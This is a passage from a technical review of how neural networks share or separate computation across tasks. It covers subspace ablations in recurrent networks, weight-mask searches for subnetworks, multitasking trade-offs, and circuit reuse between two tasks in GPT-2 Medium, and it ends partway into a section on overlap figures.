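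The 15 tasks have since become test data for other methods. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes them among its simulated datasets because their shared structure helps researchers interpret the computation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar pattern in networks trained on five kinds of economic choice. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth presented its options one after another, which requires working memory, and its subspace was almost perpendicular to the others.

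### Learning a task through its instruction alone

If a network already has the motifs that a new task needs, it should be able to learn the task without changing its recurrent weights. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by training networks on some tasks, freezing their weights, and adding one new instruction unit for the memory Anti task. They then trained only the new unit's weights, one to each recurrent unit.

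An instruction can have a large effect even though it only adds a constant to each unit's input. A small change in activity at one step changes the next step's activity by a factor of

J_t = (1 − γ) I + γ diag(σ′(i_t)) W_rec

where i_t is the total input to the units and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. These networks use softplus, σ(x) = ln(1 + e^x), whose slope is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At an input of 4 the slope is 0.98, and at −4 it is 0.02. A strongly negative instruction therefore makes a unit almost deaf to the rest of the network, so the choice of instruction changes which recurrent connections have any effect.

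| Tasks learned before freezing | Relevant motifs available | Learning of memory Anti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti and memory | Fast |
| Anti and memory Go | Anti and memory | About as fast |
| Go and memory Go | Memory only | Much slower, or failed |
| None | None | Much slower, or failed |

The second and third rows provide the best evidence because both networks had learned two tasks and differed only in whether one of those tasks was Anti or Go. General effects of earlier training, such as the larger weights that Yu and Guth found accounted for part of their speed-up, should be similar in both. The comparison with an untrained network is less informative because freezing recurrent weights before any training would make almost any task hard to learn. Each condition had five networks.

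Driscoll and colleagues also checked how the networks had solved the new task. Networks that already had both motifs reused them. Networks without an Anti motif sometimes created one through the new instruction alone and combined it with the old memory ring. This evidence of transfer is unusually complete because it connects faster learning to a specific part of the network that the new task uses.

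The researchers then repeated the experiment, holding out each of the 15 tasks in turn. For nearly all of them, performance early in training was better than in a network trained on that task alone. For two matching tasks whose motifs no other task used, training only the instruction worked less well than training the whole network. A fast version of Anti also had its own motif, but the networks learned it easily either way, so a unique motif doesn't always make a task hard to learn by training only the instruction.

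### How the activation function changes the picture

The clusters found in 2019 depended heavily on the activation function. The experimenters trained 256 networks that differed in this function, architecture, starting weights and the penalties used in training. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or a rectified linear function (which replaces negative values with zero) had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the minimum the algorithm allowed. None of the other design choices mattered as much. The experimenters could not explain the difference, and suggested that methods based on the whole pattern of activity may work better for networks without clusters.

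Driscoll and colleagues offer an explanation. They argue that motifs which could interfere with each other do best in perpendicular subspaces. Suppose that two motifs have activity patterns p and q, and that these are perpendicular:

p · q = Σ p_i q_i = 0

If activity can't be negative, no term in the sum can be negative, so every term must be zero. No unit can then be active in both patterns, so the motifs use different units. With tanh, negative terms can cancel positive ones. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular although both use both units, as in the two-unit example at the start. Softplus activity never reaches zero, so it can separate motifs only approximately. Driscoll and colleagues add that a penalty on total activity helps push non-negative motifs onto separate units.

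The tanh networks grouped the tasks in much the same way as the softplus networks did, although the grouping was not visible in single units. When task stages were grouped by how similar their patterns of variance were, the groups matched across activation functions much better than they matched those of untrained networks.

The explanation does not fit all the 2019 results. The version of tanh cut off at zero is never negative, so it should produce specialised units, but the networks that used it had few clusters. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks with the same function and report that non-negative networks generally had specialised units. The 2019 study measured specialisation by counting clusters, while Driscoll and colleagues counted how often a unit's variance was close to zero. The studies also penalised activity differently. These differences might explain the disagreement.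 It is still unclear how much specialisation depends on the sign of the activity and how much on the upper limit that both versions of tanh have.

### Units, rotations and general linear maps

Similar patterns of variance don't show that a tanh network relies on separate subspaces for separate tasks. Saha and colleagues tested this by ablation. They trained softplus and tanh networks on 11 of the tasks and looked for a matrix Q that divides the activity h into three blocks:

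z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first block should serve task A, the second task B, and the residual holds everything else. They allowed three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last.

- A permutation only reorders the units. If it can separate the tasks, they use different units.
- An orthogonal matrix, with QᵀQ = I, rotates the activity. If it can separate the tasks, they use perpendicular subspaces.
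- A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear. The tasks' subspaces can then be at any angle, though a limit on the condition number (the ratio between the most and least stretched directions) rules out extreme distortion.

A small example shows why a rotation may not be enough. Let tasks A and B need independent variables a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the network store them as

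h₁ = a + 0.6b

h₂ = 0.8b

The network can recover a as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and b as 1.25h₂. Removing a direction from the activity leaves b unaffected only if that direction is (1, 0), and leaves a unaffected only if it is (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not perpendicular, so no rotation can have both as axes. A rotation with (1, 0) as one axis has (0, 1) as the other, and removing that second axis destroys b and also changes the estimate of a to a + 0.6b, with a mean squared error of 0.36. A general linear map can use a and b as coordinates. Setting b to zero then leaves the activity (a, 0), from which the network still recovers a exactly.

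To find Q, Saha and colleagues trained it together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ L_reg

where y_A and y_B are the correct answers and L_reg keeps Q within the chosen family. Each block thus has to contain enough information for its own task. They then ran the original network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, converted the result back with Q⁻¹, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

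Their double dissociation index is

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Here Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation should harm, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the drop on the task that it should spare. If the intended drops are 0.6 and 0.5 and the unintended ones are 0.05 and 0.1, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The index is zero when the larger unintended drop equals or exceeds the smaller intended one.

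The main test compared Anti with the comparison task, which have no obvious computation in common. In the softplus network, 74 percent of units had a fractional task variance beyond ±0.5, meaning their activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. In the tanh network, only 30 percent did.

| How the map divides the activity | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
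| Units, reassigned by a search | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The rotation and the linear map show that the two tasks can be separated in the tanh network, although silencing groups of units alone would suggest that they cannot. This evidence about what the network uses supports Driscoll and colleagues' view that tanh networks have similar structure in directions that do not line up with units.

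The exact scores are less reliable. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the search does not always find the best solution. Some of the low scores for the stricter families could also be due to search failures. The linear map's score of 0.47 is the highest across all the subspace sizes and distortion limits that Saha and colleagues tried. They report single scores for this pair of tasks, without a spread over repeated training runs.

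### Could the map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues trained the map with the correct answers for both tasks, and a flexible map can find patterns in almost anything. This worry is more serious because, every 100 rounds, they estimated how much selective damage the current map would cause and kept the version with the highest estimate. They were therefore searching for a dissociation as well as for blocks that contain enough information.

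Zeroing a block in the running network and testing on new trials partly addresses the concern that the block merely correlates with a task, because zeroing such a block would do no harm. Saha and colleagues showed this effect in networks trained on a simpler problem, in which a context signal determines whether the network should report the motion or the colour of a stimulus. They found the single direction that best predicted motion and the one that best predicted colour. These directions explained about 77 and 76 percent of the variance in the motion and colour evidence, respectively, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

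They then trained linear maps on ten of these networks and compared them with two kinds of control. The first was random maps that stretch the activity by the same amounts as the learned map, but in random directions. The second was new maps trained with the correct answers shuffled.

| Map applied to the motion and colour networks | Mean DDI |
|---|---|
| Learned with correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
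| Learned with shuffled answers | 0.010 |

Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy in this problem and the intact networks reach about 87 percent, so the index can hardly exceed 0.37. A value of 0.261 is therefore a fairly strong separation, and flexibility alone clearly does not produce it. But rotations scored close to zero here, so these tanh networks store motion and colour in subspaces that are not perpendicular, and Driscoll and colleagues' argument about perpendicular subspaces does not seem to apply to them.

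Saha and colleagues did not report either control for the networks trained on 11 tasks, which produced the 0.47. For those networks, the evidence against an artefact comes from two pairs of tasks that the method did not separate. The comparison task scored at most 0.05 against both its delayed version and its context version, whichever activation function the network had. These low scores are expected because both of the other tasks include the ordinary comparison, so ablation that damages the comparison damages them too.

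A score near zero can therefore mean that two tasks use the same parts, that one task contains the other, or that the search failed. Tasks with a high score can still share parts. In the motion and colour networks, zeroing the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to 72 percent. The index does not count this effect because it considers only the two task blocks. The 2019 context tasks, with two private groups of units and one common group, could get a high score for the same reason.

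Setting a block to zero also removes its average activity, which includes the steady effect of the task instruction. An ablation might therefore harm Anti by removing information about which task to perform, rather than by preventing the network from computing the opposite direction. Replacing the block with its average activity for the current task would help separate these explanations. Weight-mask methods search the weights for the parts that a task needs, instead of dividing up the activity.

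### Retrieval results in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues applied the same three kinds of map to pre-trained vision and language models. The evidence comes from retrieval, although the abstract describes the results as dissociations "under subspace ablation". In the vision models, they trained one block to represent an image's content and another its artistic style, using photographs redrawn in the styles of various paintings. For each test image, they looked up the 99 nearest images in each block and counted how many shared its content or its style.

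In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style block were 1.1 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block when the map could only reorder units. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. For content, the ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other vision models followed the same order, but in the ResNet family even the linear map barely separated content from style. In language models, rotations and linear maps also separated the syntax and meaning of sentences much better than single units did.

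The vision experiments had two good controls. The ratios stayed close to 1 when the labels were shuffled. The researchers also found no double dissociation when they tried to separate an image's category from its content, which determines the category.

These results show only that the models contain information about content and style in a form that a linear map can separate. Nobody removed the content block to test whether the model would lose the ability to recognise objects but still judge textures, which Saha and colleagues name as a natural next step. This test matters because the most informative single directions in the motion and colour networks had almost no effect on behaviour. The results also do not show how a model divides its machinery between tasks, because content and style are properties of an image, not tasks that the models had learned.

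### Following a disturbance through time

An ablation at every time step does not show when a part of the network matters or where its influence goes next. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, measures how a small disturbance at one moment changes the activity at later moments. If u_t is the disturbance and δh_t is the resulting change in activity, then to first order

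δh_{t+1} = J_t δh_t + u_t

where J_t is the matrix of local effects given earlier. A disturbance at time s therefore reaches a later time t through the product

P_{t,s} = J_{t−1} J_{t−2} ⋯ J_s

The Green's operator P collects these products for every pair of times. For a real network, P is too large to store, but running the equation forwards or backwards through time gives its effect on any chosen disturbance.

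A toy example shows what this can add. Take two networks with two units, x and y:

Network 1: x_{t+1} = a x_t + c y_t, y_{t+1} = b y_t

Network 2: x_{t+1} = a x_t, y_{t+1} = b y_t

If both start with the same x and with y = 0, then y stays at zero and x is the same in both networks at every step. Their matrices also have the same eigenvalues, a and b, so a standard analysis of how fast disturbances grow or fade finds no difference. But if something disturbs y by 1, then k steps later x has changed by

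c (a^k − b^k) / (a − b)

in the first network and by nothing in the second. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the change is 1 after one step, 1.4 after two and 1.51 after three.

Zeroing y would reveal no difference either, because y is already zero. The first network has a route from y to x, but it carries no signal during normal operation. The Green's operator describes how the network would respond to a disturbance, so it may include routes that a task never uses.

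Hazelden applied the method to a 256-unit network trained on Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks. For each stage of each task he computed a reduced version of the operator, G, and compared stages of different tasks with

S = ⟨G₁, G₂⟩ / (‖G₁‖ ‖G₂‖)

which is 1 when two response patterns have the same shape. He then checked whether the pairs known to share a motif scored higher than the rest. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with a common motif scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without one, so 0.5 is chance.

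| Measure of similarity between task stages | AUC |
|---|---|
| Task variance | 0.941 |
| Green's operator | 0.920 |
| Covariance of activity | 0.852 |
| Strength of responses, ignoring direction | 0.785 |

The new measure recovered the motifs better than the covariance of activity did, but not quite as well as task variance, which is much simpler to compute. Driscoll and colleagues had used a form of task variance to identify candidate shared motifs, which may give it an advantage in this test. Part of every score may also come from timing, since two memory periods resemble each other whatever information the network stores. When Hazelden shuffled the motif labels but kept the type of stage fixed, the Green's operator still had an AUC of 0.812, compared with 0.920 for the original labels, a difference that timing does not explain.

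The method adds information about time. In a task that calls for an immediate response, only 1.7 percent of the response energy (the squared size of the changes) spanned long intervals, compared with 35.3 percent in memory Go. Before training, the figure was about 0.05 percent for both tasks, so training created the responses across long intervals that the memory task needs.

However, Hazelden also reports that the grouping of tasks differed between models, although memory for angles and the processing of comparisons were among the most stable parts. Although the two category-matching tasks share their attractors in Driscoll and colleagues' analysis, Hazelden found that their responses were almost equal in strength but quite different in direction. Perhaps this is because the two tasks store the same category but require opposite decisions based on it.

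The measure may be related to transfer because a change in the weights disturbs the activity at every step, so the same operator P helps determine the gradients during training. In Hazelden's main network, tasks with similar responses did tend to have aligned gradients, so a small training step on one should help the other. But the relationship added nothing distinctive once he accounted for task variance, so he does not claim that the measure uniquely predicts transfer or interference. Testing that would require measured learning speeds, such as those from the experiments that trained only a new instruction.

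## Weight masks that search for shared and separate subnetworks

The ablations in recurrent networks removed units or directions of activity, but two tasks can use the same unit through different weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare units to wires, which carry information while the weights do the computing. They therefore searched trained networks for the weights each task needs and checked whether different tasks need the same ones.

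### Learning which weights to keep

The experimenters freeze the trained network and give each weight w_i a number l_i. They keep each weight with probability σ(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_i)), which starts at 0.9. At each training step, they draw a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, multiply each weight by its mask entry b_i, and measure the loss on one subtask, such as addition in a network that can also multiply.

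A hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so they first compute a smooth version of it:

s_i = σ( l_i − log(log U₁ / log U₂) )

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The mask entry b_i is 1 if s_i is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 with probability σ(l_i). The forward pass uses b_i, but the backward pass treats it as s_i, which gives an approximate gradient for l_i.

Training also adds a penalty, α Σ l_i, which pushes every l_i down at the same rate. An l_i stays above zero only if lowering it would raise the subtask loss enough to offset the penalty. The final mask keeps the weights whose l_i is above zero, and these form the subnetwork for that subtask. Its entries must be 0 or 1 because a mask that could also rescale the weights might create a new function.

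If α is too small, both masks keep weights that neither task needs, so the tasks seem to share more than they do. If it is too large, the masks remove weights that the tasks need. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the full task, raised α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowered it slightly.

They tested for two properties, both of which are matters of degree. A network specialises if it uses different weights for very different functions. It reuses weights if it performs the same function with the same weights wherever that function occurs.

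### Two operations, and one operation twice

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained a five-layer feed-forward network and an LSTM to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two extra inputs indicated which one to perform.

With only the addition weights left, both networks added perfectly and hardly ever multiplied correctly. The feed-forward network usually added even when the input specified multiplication. The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. But multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if every addition weight had also served multiplication, the shared weights would have made up only about 26 percent of all the weights in the two masks. This is one reason to judge separation by accuracy after an ablation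 instead of by counting weights.

The ablations show only a partial separation between addition and multiplication. Removing the addition weights from the feed-forward network cut its accuracy to 13 percent on addition and 69 percent on multiplication. Removing the multiplication weights cut it to 20 percent on addition and 17 percent on multiplication, so this was not a double dissociation. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights left accuracy on both operations at 6 percent or lower.

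The test for reuse required the network to do two additions. It received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. The numbers in both pairs had the same distribution, so one adder could have handled both. A feed-forward network can't compute two different sums with the same adder simultaneously, so the experimenters gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero. One kind of LSTM received both pairs together during training, and another received them one after the other.

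None of these networks reused much. The table shows the results of removing the weights in the first pair's mask. Because the pairs have separate input and output units, removing weights in those layers would separate the pairs in any network. The last two columns therefore show a second test, in which the experimenters removed the first pair's weights only from the hidden layers and kept all the input and output weights that the full task needed. Guessing gives 1 percent accuracy.

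| Accuracy (percent) | First pair, all layers | Second pair, all layers | First pair, hidden layers only | Second pair, hidden layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 20 | 94 | 7 | 62 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | 2 | 100 | 16 | 97 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4 | 96 | 25 | 94 |

The LSTMs had evidently learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights. The feed-forward network separated the two sums less completely, since the second pair fell to 62 percent in the hidden-layer test. The networks separated two identical operations with separate inputs and outputs more cleanly than two different operations with shared ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on whether the computations are alike.

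To check that the method did not always report separation, they also built a network in which sharing was certain. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the pairs. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. The same architecture can therefore use one adder for both sums, although ordinary training did not lead to that solution.

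Another experiment used images of handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed way for each new task. The network needed only a new first layer to undo the rearrangement and could have reused all the others. The experimenters retrained the first layer for every task, trained the masks together with the weights, and froze the weights that earlier tasks occupied. As long as free weights remained, less than 20 percent of a task's weights came from earlier tasks. Sharing rose considerably in the later layers when the experimenters initialized each mask to strongly favor old weights, but doing so requires knowing in advance which weights the new task should reuse.

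They suggest this may be because ordinary networks are bad at routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format. But its weights transform information as they move it, so the two pairs tend to arrive in different formats.

Failure to reuse weights could also limit generalisation. If a network has to compute both a × b and (c + d) × e, a single multiplier would learn from both kinds of example, and could apply what it learned about large numbers in one expression to the other. Two separate multipliers would each have to learn multiplication independently, and each may fail on numbers it has not seen in its own expression.

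### Tasks that must run at the same time

In *Geometry of Shared Representations*, Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues (2019), who study human multitasking, offer a different account of when networks share representations. Their example is a network that sees a colour and a word, and can respond to either by speaking or by pointing. If speaking and pointing share one representation of colour and one of words, every example with a colour helps the network learn both colour tasks. But if the network has to name the colour and point to the word at the same time, both representations are active and both responses are switched on, so the word interferes with speaking and the colour with pointing. A separate representation for each task avoids this interference but takes longer to learn.

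Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, derived the cost in a simplified linear network. Let M be the number of input groups, which is also the number of output groups, Q the number of tasks the network can perform at once, and t the training time. Then

t² ∝ Q/M

With M fixed, a network that can perform four tasks at once takes twice as long to train as a network that can perform only one. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* reaches the similarly pessimistic conclusion that even modest sharing severely restricts how many tasks a network can run at once without interference.

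Musslick and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on nine tasks, one task at a time. All nine applied the same function, but to different input features or with different output units. Tasks that read the same features developed similar representations, and the network then made more errors when it performed two tasks together. Tasks that read separate features developed less similar representations. As in the double-addition result, a common function was not enough to produce much sharing.

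*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) tested the account in a deeper network for a simulated drone. The network received a GPS position and an image, and had to output either a location or an object type. Pairing each input with each output gave four tasks. One experiment fixed the proportion of hidden units that the tasks shared. More overlap made learning faster but caused more errors when two tasks ran together. Some errors remained even with no overlap, so shared units were not the only source of interference.

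They then let the network learn which units to use, starting from a state that favoured sharing, and varied how often it had to perform two tasks at once during training. As this rose from 0 to 90 percent of the time, the tasks' average activity became less correlated, especially in later layers, and learning slowed. Every network saw the same examples in the same order, so differences in the data can't explain the effect. Correlated activity is weaker evidence than an ablation that tasks use the same units, but the first experiment controlled the overlap directly and found the same conflict.

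Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues tracked a geometric measure of separation during training. It correlated at 0.96 with errors on simultaneous tasks, even when the researchers alternated between the two kinds of training, which made both rise and fall. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, apply the same idea to people, who can learn to repeat speech aloud while typing a written text but find it almost impossible to read aloud while taking dictation.

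Having to run tasks at the same time can therefore produce separation, but separation also occurs without that requirement. The LSTM that received its pairs one after the other still learned addition twice.

### Missing combinations and missing classes

Csordás and colleagues next asked whether networks that follow language-like commands reuse general rules. The SCAN dataset contains commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into a sequence of moves. One standard test leaves every combination with "jump" out of the training data, and networks usually fail on these combinations. This failure alone doesn't show whether a network lacks a general rule for "twice" or has never learned to apply the rule to "jump".

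To distinguish these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, including combinations with "jump". They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted data, where "jump" appears only by itself. They reasoned that if the network handled "walk twice" and "jump twice" with the same rule, the mask would have to keep the weights for that rule, and "jump twice" should still work. But accuracy fell sharply on the combinations missing from the restricted data. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights leading to the "jump" move. They conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations, and that the solution was probably not compositional.

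The experiment shows that some weights matter for combinations with "jump" and not for the rest of the data. The conclusion about rules is less certain, because the penalty favors the smallest subnetwork that works on the restricted data. The mask may therefore keep a minimal route for "jump" alone and cut the connections that link "jump" to a general rule for "twice", even if the original network used that rule.

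Transformers trained on five kinds of math problems gave a similar result. Masks trained on easy problems performed worse on hard ones, even though the unmasked networks had learned both and the same mathematical rules apply to both.

In image classifiers, the experimenters trained a mask on nine of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset and then tested all ten. They left the output layer's connections to the missing class in place, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the earlier layers. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small network and by almost 100 percent in a network with 110 layers, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. When the missing class was "airplane", the small network mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

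These drops don't show how many weights belong to a single class. When the training data contain no airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so suppressing it lowers the loss, and the mask might need to remove only a few important connections to do that.

### Subnetworks for parts of a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about compositional solutions. They asked whether a network that learns a combined rule computes each part of the rule separately. They call this property structural compositionality and the parts subroutines.

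In one task used by Lepori and colleagues, a network sees four images of two shapes and has to find the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The odd image breaks at least one of these conditions. After training a network on this combined rule, they froze its weights and trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" matters. If the network is structurally compositional, the subnetwork kept by the mask should detect violations of "inside" better than violations of "contact". Removing that subnetwork from the full network should leave a network that detects violations of "contact" better than violations of "inside".

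Other image tasks involved the number of shapes. In the language tasks, the network had to find the ungrammatical sentence among four, and the subroutines detected whether a particular word, such as the subject or the verb, was singular or plural. The experimenters used two convolutional networks and a small version of BERT. They excluded a vision transformer because it did not learn the image tasks well enough.

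The subnetworks performed better on their own subroutine than on the other in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine. The ablations were less consistent, with a statistically significant difference between the two subroutines in eight of the 16. In one network, for example, removing the weights for "contact" selectively harmed performance on "contact", but removing those for "number" had no clear selective effect. Lepori and colleagues conclude that many networks implement at least some subroutines in separable subnetworks, although most do not divide the task perfectly.

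They also compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on other objectives. Pretraining made the ablation results more consistent in BERT, though two of the three pretrained models failed to learn one of the four language tasks. It brought no clear benefit for images. Because BERT was pretrained on general text and the image network only on pictures from the experiment's own tasks, the results don't show that pretraining helps language networks more than vision networks.

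The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly test different properties. Lepori and colleagues tested whether different subroutines use different weights (specialisation), and Csordás and colleagues also found some specialisation. Their negative result from 2020 concerns the reuse of one function in different places. The odd-one-out tasks can't test this because the same network processes all four images or sentences, which guarantees reuse across them.

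Lepori and colleagues point out another difference, which is that the SCAN experiment looked for the weights needed for a subset of commands, not for a subnetwork that performs a general operation such as "repeat". A network could contain such a subnetwork and still fail on new combinations. Lepori and colleagues leave open how structural compositionality relates to generalisation.

### Can a mask create the subnetwork it finds?

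Training a mask is a form of learning, and it can produce a function that the original network never computed. Suppose a network's output is a + b − b, where two connections carrying b cancel out, so the network always returns a. An experimenter who trains a mask on addition will find a subnetwork that computes a + b, because the mask can delete the negative connection.

Csordás and colleagues reduced this risk by training masks only on subtasks that the full network already performed well. They also tested whether masked layers still worked with the original network by masking roughly half the layers and leaving the rest complete. If the mask had created a new computation, the complete layers should not have been able to work with it, but accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feed-forward network trained on double addition, though a smaller version behaved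 like the other networks.

Even a subnetwork that really performs a task may be only one of several that can. In the double-addition networks, the experimenters removed the hidden-layer weights that the mask had selected for the first pair, but left the input and output layers complete. Accuracy on both pairs stayed at around 90 percent. Other hidden weights could evidently add the first pair too, as long as their connections to the inputs and outputs remained, so the selected weights were sufficient for the task but not necessary.

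Training a mask several times can reveal some of this redundancy. In a small image classifier, two masks trained on the same pair of classes overlapped by 93 percent on average. In one of the networks that Lepori and colleagues studied, three masks for "inside" were almost identical, but three masks for "number" overlapped by only 13 to 52 percent, depending on the layer. The weights common to the "inside" masks overlapped very little with those common to the "number" masks. This is weak evidence of separation, because so few weights appeared in all three "number" masks that a high overlap was hardly possible.

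Lepori and colleagues also trained masks on untrained networks with random weights. These masks still produced subnetworks that performed one subroutine better than the other. In the convolutional network tested this way, the difference was not significantly smaller than in trained networks for any of the six subroutines. A working subnetwork is therefore poor evidence about what the original network does.

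Removing the subnetwork was more informative. In the random convolutional networks, it reduced performance on both subroutines to chance, and in random versions of BERT it often harmed performance on the wrong subroutine. Ablation results differed significantly between trained and random networks in seven of the ten cases compared.

This control may still be too lenient. For each trained network and subroutine, the experimenters tried 24 combinations of mask settings and chose the one that gave the most selective damage on validation data. They then reused those settings for the random networks. Tuning the settings only on trained networks could explain some of the difference between trained and random networks, and repeating the search for each random network would show how much.

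## Circuits and task vectors shared between language tasks

Training a mask can create a subnetwork that the original network never used. Many researchers who study language models therefore look for a task's circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for the model's behaviour, without training anything. They copy activity from one prompt into another and follow the effect through the intact model. This work is slow, and if every task had a completely different circuit, it would reveal little about the model as a whole. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 384 attention heads, and then tested whether part of the first circuit could improve performance on the second task.

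The first task is to name an indirect object. In one prompt, Matthew and Robert have fun at school, and the text ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The correct next word is "Matthew", and GPT-2 Medium always preferred the correct name to the other one. The second task is to name an object's colour. One prompt gives a solved example with other objects, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks, "What color is the pencil?" The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 percent of the time.

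### Path patching

If an experimenter replaces one head's activity and the answer changes, the head may have affected the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these routes. It needs two prompts with different answers, such as prompt A, which ends with "Matthew gave a ring to", and prompt B, which ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on prompt A and save all its activity.
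2. Do the same for prompt B.
3. Run prompt B again, but give one head (the sender) its activity from prompt A. Hold the later heads at their saved values from B, except for chosen receivers, which compute their activity afresh.
4. Run prompt B once more with the receivers' new activity, and measure how much the model's preference between "Matthew" and "Robert" changes.

The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Merullo and colleagues first looked for heads that affected the logits directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on back through the model.

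They could also choose which part of a receiving head to patch. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for every token it can read. It gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query, then sums the values using these weights. Patching the query shows which earlier heads influence which tokens the head attends to, while patching the values shows which earlier heads supply the information. The feed-forward layers recomputed their output throughout, so an effect counted as direct may still pass through them.

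### What each kind of head does

For the prompt about Matthew and Robert, the circuit works as follows:

- Duplicate-token and induction heads detect, at the second "Robert", that the name has occurred before.
- Inhibition heads carry this information to the last token, where it changes the mover heads' queries so that they give "Robert" less weight.
- Mover heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Matthew".
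- A negative mover head attends to the second "Robert" and lowers its logit. This head had the largest direct effect of all.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had found a similar circuit in the smaller GPT-2 Small in 2022.

The colour circuit begins and ends with the same kinds of head, mostly the same individual heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads match "pencil" in the question with "pencil" in the list, and mover heads copy a colour. Content-gatherer heads replace the inhibition heads in the middle of the circuit. They carry information about the object being asked about to the last token, which draws the mover heads' attention towards the right colour. When the experimenters stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 percent, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent.

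The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they attended to the right colour as well as the wrong ones. Replacing their activity slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer. The negative mover head spent most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and had little effect.

Merullo and colleagues took the top 2 percent of heads at each stage of the search. The two resulting circuits had 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of them (78 percent) belonged to both. The other seven were the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head in one circuit, and three content gatherers in the other.

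### Repairing the colour task

The model's mistakes in the colour task suggested that the mover heads might be choosing badly between three colours. If so, a good inhibition signal should help them, as it does in the name task. To test this, the experimenters forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on the colour task (percent) |
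|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1 |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5 |
| All four | 93.7 |

The adjustment introduced no new mistakes. However, the experimenters had to know the right answer so they could direct the heads to the wrong answers, so the high accuracy does not mean the model could have solved the task by itself. The experiment tests how the rest of the model responds to a signal it normally receives only in the other task.

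The result for the negative mover head is less surprising. This head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers should help in almost any task. The inhibition heads provide better evidence of a common mechanism because they work mainly through the mover heads. After the adjustment, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percent on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that originally affected the logits most also tended to gain most (a rank correlation of 0.69). One inhibition head also affects the logits directly, but not by enough to explain the improvement.

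Comparing the two circuits in normal operation would not have revealed this, because the inhibition heads are not part of the colour circuit. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads still works in the colour task, but it normally carries no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may act before the content gatherers have finished.

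### What an overlap figure depends on

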